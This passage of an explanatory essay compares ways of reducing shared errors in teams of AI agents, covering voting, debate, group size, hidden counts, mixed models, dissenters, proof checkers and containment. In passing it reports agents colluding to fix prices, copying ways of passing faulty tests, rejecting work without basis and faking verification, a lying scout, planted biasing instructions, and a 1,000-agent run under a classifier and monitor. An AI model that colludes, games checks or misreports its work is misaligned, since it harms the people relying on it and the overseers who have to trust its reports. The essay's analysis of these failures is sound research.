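| Everyone reads everyone, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Fewer links, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| A central agent combines the answers, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting alone had the best average with both models. It also took the least computation of the group methods because each agent answered only once. Qwen's average after five rounds of debate was lower than a single agent's, although Choi and colleagues write that debate consistently outperforms a single agent. With a larger Qwen model, which they tested on two benchmarks, the best debates scored about the same as voting.

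Voting helped these small models, even though Li and Hai found that repeated runs of one model made almost the same mistakes. The type of task probably explains the difference. Li and Hai's models judged finished work, while the small models had to work out answers themselves, and slips in working out an answer vary from one attempt to the next. In arithmetic, where such slips are common, one Qwen agent was right 81% of the time and a vote of five was right 99% of the time.

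### Why discussion need not help

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for an answer, and an agent answers by drawing a ball. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer it read.

Suppose six of an agent's ten balls stand for the right answer, so it is right 60% of the time. It reads answers from five peers that are also right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five are right, which leaves the agent with nine right balls out of 15, or 60% again. In a lucky round all five peers are right and its chance rises to 11 in 15. In an unlucky round only one is right and its chance falls to 7 in 15. In general, an agent with S balls and a chance p of being right, which reads n peers with an average chance q, can expect a new chance of

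(Sp + nq)/(S + n).

If q equals p, this equals p. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Reading their output helps an agent that is weaker than its peers and hurts one that is stronger.

Discussion can still make the final vote less accurate, even if it makes no agent less accurate on average. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If a debate brings them all to the same answer and their average accuracy remains 60%, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because the agents' errors are no longer independent.

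Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. Qwen's arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with that finding. If the agents had only converged, the vote after a debate should have been right about 81% of the time, but after five rounds it was right only 67% of the time, so the debate probably did some harm.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and never assess reasons, so it doesn't show whether a good argument helps. If agents recognise a correct argument more easily than they find one, discussion should raise their accuracy.

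Choi and colleagues also looked for ways to make debates reach the right answer more often. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, accuracy in five-round debates rose from about 71% to 83%. An answer key isn't available in real use, so they tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, an agent kept its answer if it matched the majority's. In another, it adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average accuracy of debate to between 74% and 76%, which was still slightly lower than a vote without any debate.

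Debate did beat voting in some cases. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist, the agents answered 84.2% of medical questions correctly by debating and 82.4% by voting, a difference of about five questions. On school mathematics problems, agents with a similar mix of roles did much worse in debate than in a vote.

Voting can also strengthen an arbitrary preference. Suppose agents must choose between two equally good suppliers, and each independently picks A 55% of the time. A majority of 11 agents then picks A 63% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 84% of the time. The same effect makes voting useful when agents lean slightly towards a correct answer. Following one randomly chosen agent would keep the figure at 55%, and drawing lots between the suppliers would bring it to 50%.

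### When agents know different things

Discussion is more useful when each agent has different evidence. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) studied this in *Flag Game*, a paper from Harvard University and the company NTT Research. A program picks a country's flag and shows each agent only a small part of it. The agents then exchange guesses, sometimes with a reason, and try to name the country. A piece that shows white next to red could belong to France or Peru, but an agent that sees blue can rule out Peru.

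In groups of GPT-4o agents playing the flag game, talking in pairs raised average accuracy above what the agents had achieved alone. This result is consistent with Choi and colleagues' theorem, because a message in the game can contain evidence that the recipient lacks.

The benefit depended on group size. In *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams*, Engelland (2026) reports that groups ranged from four to 128 agents and accuracy peaked at 16. Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country. Larger groups did so less often but split more often, with one camp supporting the right country and another a plausible rival. In one example, four agents had too little evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 divided between France and Peru.

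In the paper, the program picks each speaker and listener, so agents can't seek out like-minded partners. That doesn't quite match what Pavlova told Engelland, that members of a large group mostly talk to those who already sound like them. A likelier cause is that an agent's memory holds at most eight messages, so in a group of 64 it contains the views of only a few others at a time. Meanwhile, agents whose piece fits Peru keep sending new messages in support of Peru.

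A split may be better for a human reader than agreement on a wrong answer, because it shows that the question is still open. A limit of 16 agents would be hard to justify outside the game. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about swarms doing real work, and the best size presumably depends on how many agents it takes to cover the evidence.

Sometimes neither a vote nor a discussion is enough to overcome a shared bias. In an Anthropic test, relevant facts were scattered among four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option. Only groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents usually chose the better one. Groups using other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A vote before the discussion would probably have failed too, because most of what each agent knew favoured the worse option. A single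 agent with all the facts did better, so the best remedy is to share the documents themselves, if one agent can take them all in.

### Fewer links

Removing links between agents slows the spread of a bias. In Nguyen and colleagues' discussions among five agents, groups in which all agents read one another ended with more stereotypes than groups linked in a chain. With Llama-3.1-70B, 70.7% of discussions stayed free of stereotypes when all the links were in place. The study also tested two structures between the full group and the chain. Keeping 60% of the links raised the share to 80.8%, and keeping 40% added only another two to three points, so a moderate cut brought most of the benefit, at least for this model.

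In Choi and colleagues' debates, having fewer links between agents made almost no difference to accuracy. When the researchers sent every answer through one central agent, accuracy fell below that of an agent working alone. A central agent keeps the number of links low, but it exposes all the other agents to its mistakes.

Removing links also has little effect if agents can watch one another's behaviour. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete to sell goods, each for its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

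Isolating agents can make their similar behaviour more harmful. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they had no other way to coordinate. They all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic suggests that a forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this.

How much a group loses when its agents work in isolation depends on the task. Anthropic also had agents search software for security flaws, either separately or as a group of 45 sharing a forum. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computing. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an organisation that can afford to run both has reason to do so.

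### Hiding names and counts

An agent may abandon its own view because it sees who holds a different one or how many others do. A system can remove these cues by passing on the reasons for each opinion without names or totals. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, visible totals led some songs to win by wide margins, and in Bellina and colleagues' tests, agents conformed more to their own group.

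Hiding everything would also remove useful information, since agreement among independent agents is evidence. One compromise is to hide how many agents agree until each has committed to an answer. Lee and Lee propose a similar but untested approach for people, in which the screen could delay showing that agents agree when they converge quickly. Names should also stay in the logs so that people can trace an error to its source.

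Better instructions may work as well as hiding the information. In one version of the flag game, every agent saw all the others' current guesses. As Pavlova and Tanaka more strongly advised the agents to consider their peers' guesses, the average share of agents that ended on the right country rose from 54% to 81%. When agents talked in pairs, stronger advice helped only up to a point, beyond which it could spread wrong guesses.

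### Asking for outside evidence

In Li and colleagues' chains, later agents became more certain because they repeatedly read the same reason. Lee and Lee suggest "cross-agent firewalls" to counter this. An agent would need evidence from outside the group, such as a document or a test result, to change its answer. Disagreement from other agents would not be enough.

This proposal is sensible but untested. Such a rule would not have prevented the mistake behind the July attack, because the agents had a real research paper to cite for their belief in an inspector. Software would have to check at least that a source exists and contains the claim, and agents could still misread the source in the same way.

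The rule could also silence an agent that knows something the others can't verify. Anthropic describes this as a general problem of trust. It had an agent make decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As that scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More suspicion would help against the liar but hurt in the test with scattered facts. Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so more capable models may be better at telling the two situations apart.

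### Different models

Mixing different models is a way to reduce the errors that copies of one model share. In the flag game, teams that mixed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams that used only one of them. The two models were about equally accurate when they worked alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong guesses usually fitted the piece of flag it saw, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that the piece ruled out.

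Roles mattered too. Pavlova and Tanaka tried a version in which a manager that never saw the flag had to decide from eight agents' reports. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%, but with only 60 trials, that gap is weak evidence. Engelland overstates the difference by writing that the model worst at seeing flags made the best manager, since the two models' accuracy was so similar.

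Five copies of Qwen gained a lot from voting on arithmetic, so Tanaka's statement to Engelland that "Voting only works if the population is diverse" is too strong. Diversity matters most for errors that a model makes every time. Even there it offers limited protection, because models from different companies also share many errors.

### Dissenters and other defences

An assigned dissenter ensures that no agent faces a unanimous majority. In Bellina and colleagues' tests, even a minority of correct answers greatly reduced conformity. But an agent that must always object will also object to correct answers, and once the others know its role, they learn little from its objections.

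Nguyen and colleagues tested a broader form of this, in which every agent had to critique the others' reasoning. The table shows how often agents without group identities avoided stereotypes on one benchmark.

| Model | One agent | Cooperating agents | Critical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 39.4% | 43.3% |

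Criticism undid part of the damage that cooperation had done in the two weaker models. Groups that used criticism never did better than a single agent, although the groups again faced the stricter test.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to protect groups from deliberate attack. They planted an instruction to favour or disadvantage a social group in one or more agents, then tested four existing defences. One instructed agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and another instructed them to act against such messages. The other two were "memory vaccines", which gave agents invented memories of refusing a malicious message or of warning other agents about one. The researchers' own defence was to include more neutral agents.

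Most of these defences helped a little, and adding neutral agents helped most, perhaps because it diluted the influence of the attacked ones. None was enough to protect the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B. Only 3 to 6% of its discussions stayed free of stereotypes across the conditions compared. The paper's chart shows these results between 40 and 50% because the researchers rescaled them to fit beside the other models, as they explain in the caption. GPT-4o-mini held up fairly well under attack in groups of up to 16, so the choice of model seems to have mattered more than the defence.

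### When safeguards become part of the problem

Each extra reviewer or rule gives agents more to coordinate. Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology News reports that Jeremy McEntire, an engineer, gave 28 programming tasks to four kinds of system. A single agent completed all 28. A hierarchy with one agent in charge completed 64%, and agents that coordinated through a shared environment completed 32%. A pipeline, in which agents worked one after another, made plans but completed none of the tasks.

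McEntire then added mechanisms to the pipeline to prevent dysfunction, but they caused it instead. Agents rejected work for reasons with no basis in fact, governance rules conflicted, and some results looked verified but weren't. He attributes this to agents passing on summaries and then reviewing one another's work against the same shortened criteria. In a drug factory, for example, agents might clear a batch because the paperwork is in order, although nobody has fixed the fault. He recommends judging such a system by its results, such as how much of a batch is usable, rather than by whether it followed the procedure.

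The advice is sound, but these tests are weak evidence against groups or safeguards in general. A single agent had already completed every task, so no group could do better. The pipeline completed nothing even without the safeguards, so we can learn little from it about how the same safeguards would affect a system that works.

McEntire also claims that the failures don't depend on how the system is built, but Anthropic's game-building test suggests that they do depend on the model. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of changes that agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 merged into the common code fell sharply. Agents running on newer models merged most of their changes, but some did so by hardly touching one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high success rate with real sharing of files, and the games were bad with every model, including Sonnet 5.

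### Why a proof checker is different

When agents review one another, a mistake that they all find convincing will pass. A proof checker applies fixed rules, so it rejects a false step no matter how many agents accept it. It also accepts a valid proof that only a few agents find, which a majority vote would almost certainly reject. If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of finding a valid proof, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

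Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in August 2026, used this kind of check. Dozens of agents worked under one researcher for eleven days and proved 29,511 theorems. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic reports that the proof checker Lean and two other programs verified the result, and that a comparison confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement in Lean's mathematical library.

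The agents also reviewed one another's work, but only to avoid wasted effort. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, an agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned argument. The second agent redid the calculation, found the objection was right and dropped its plan. Choi and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of exchange, in which an agent changes its mind because of a reason it can check.

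The project needed more organised communication. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, explains that earlier attempts had failed because agents lost track of the state of the proof and repeated one another's work. Its platform, Prove2Me, gave the agents a shared map of which statements depended on which others.

An external check is useful only if it measures the right thing. The faulty programming tests in Vaid's experiments were external checks too, and agents copied one another's ways of passing them. Most decisions can't be fully checked this way. For example, software can look up the closing date of a farm grant and confirm that an application contains the required forms, but it can't prove that the grant scheme treats small farms fairly.

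### Containing a team of 1,000

Anthropic's later run with 1,000 agents added safeguards against harmful actions. Martin says each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. A single gateway connected the agents to the model, the shared code and the shared database. A classifier screened commands and file edits, a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions offline, and a grader checked what the agents submitted to the shared code.

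These layers address failures like July's, when agents reached outside systems, more than shared bias. The agents could still read one another's notes, so a mistaken idea about how to proceed could have spread. Anthropic reports no comparison without the safeguards, so it's unclear how much they prevented. But the run does show that a large team can finish with them in place. The agents used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes) as in the August run, although they also started with 47 results from that run.

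The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | What it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers, then a vote | Copying of early mistakes | Good for questions with short answers, mostly from small models | Ignores facts that only one agent has; can enlarge an arbitrary preference |
| Fewer links | Spread of a bias | Moderate for stereotypes; no clear gain in accuracy | Useful facts may not reach everyone |
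| Hiding names and counts | Conformity | Indirect | Removes evidence about who is reliable |
| Outside evidence before a change | Repetition that passes for new support | Untested | Extra checking; may silence an agent that is right |
| Different models | Errors that copies share | Mixed, with mostly small gains | More systems to maintain; weak models can outvote strong ones |
| Assigned dissenter | Unanimous pressure | Mixed | Also opposes right answers |
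| Limit on group size | Splits and failures of coordination | Weak outside toy tasks | Less evidence and less work done |
| External check | Any shared error the check covers | Strong in mathematics | Rarely available; agents can exploit a faulty one |
| Isolation and monitoring | Harmful actions, more than bias | One successful run without a comparison | Extra computing and engineering |
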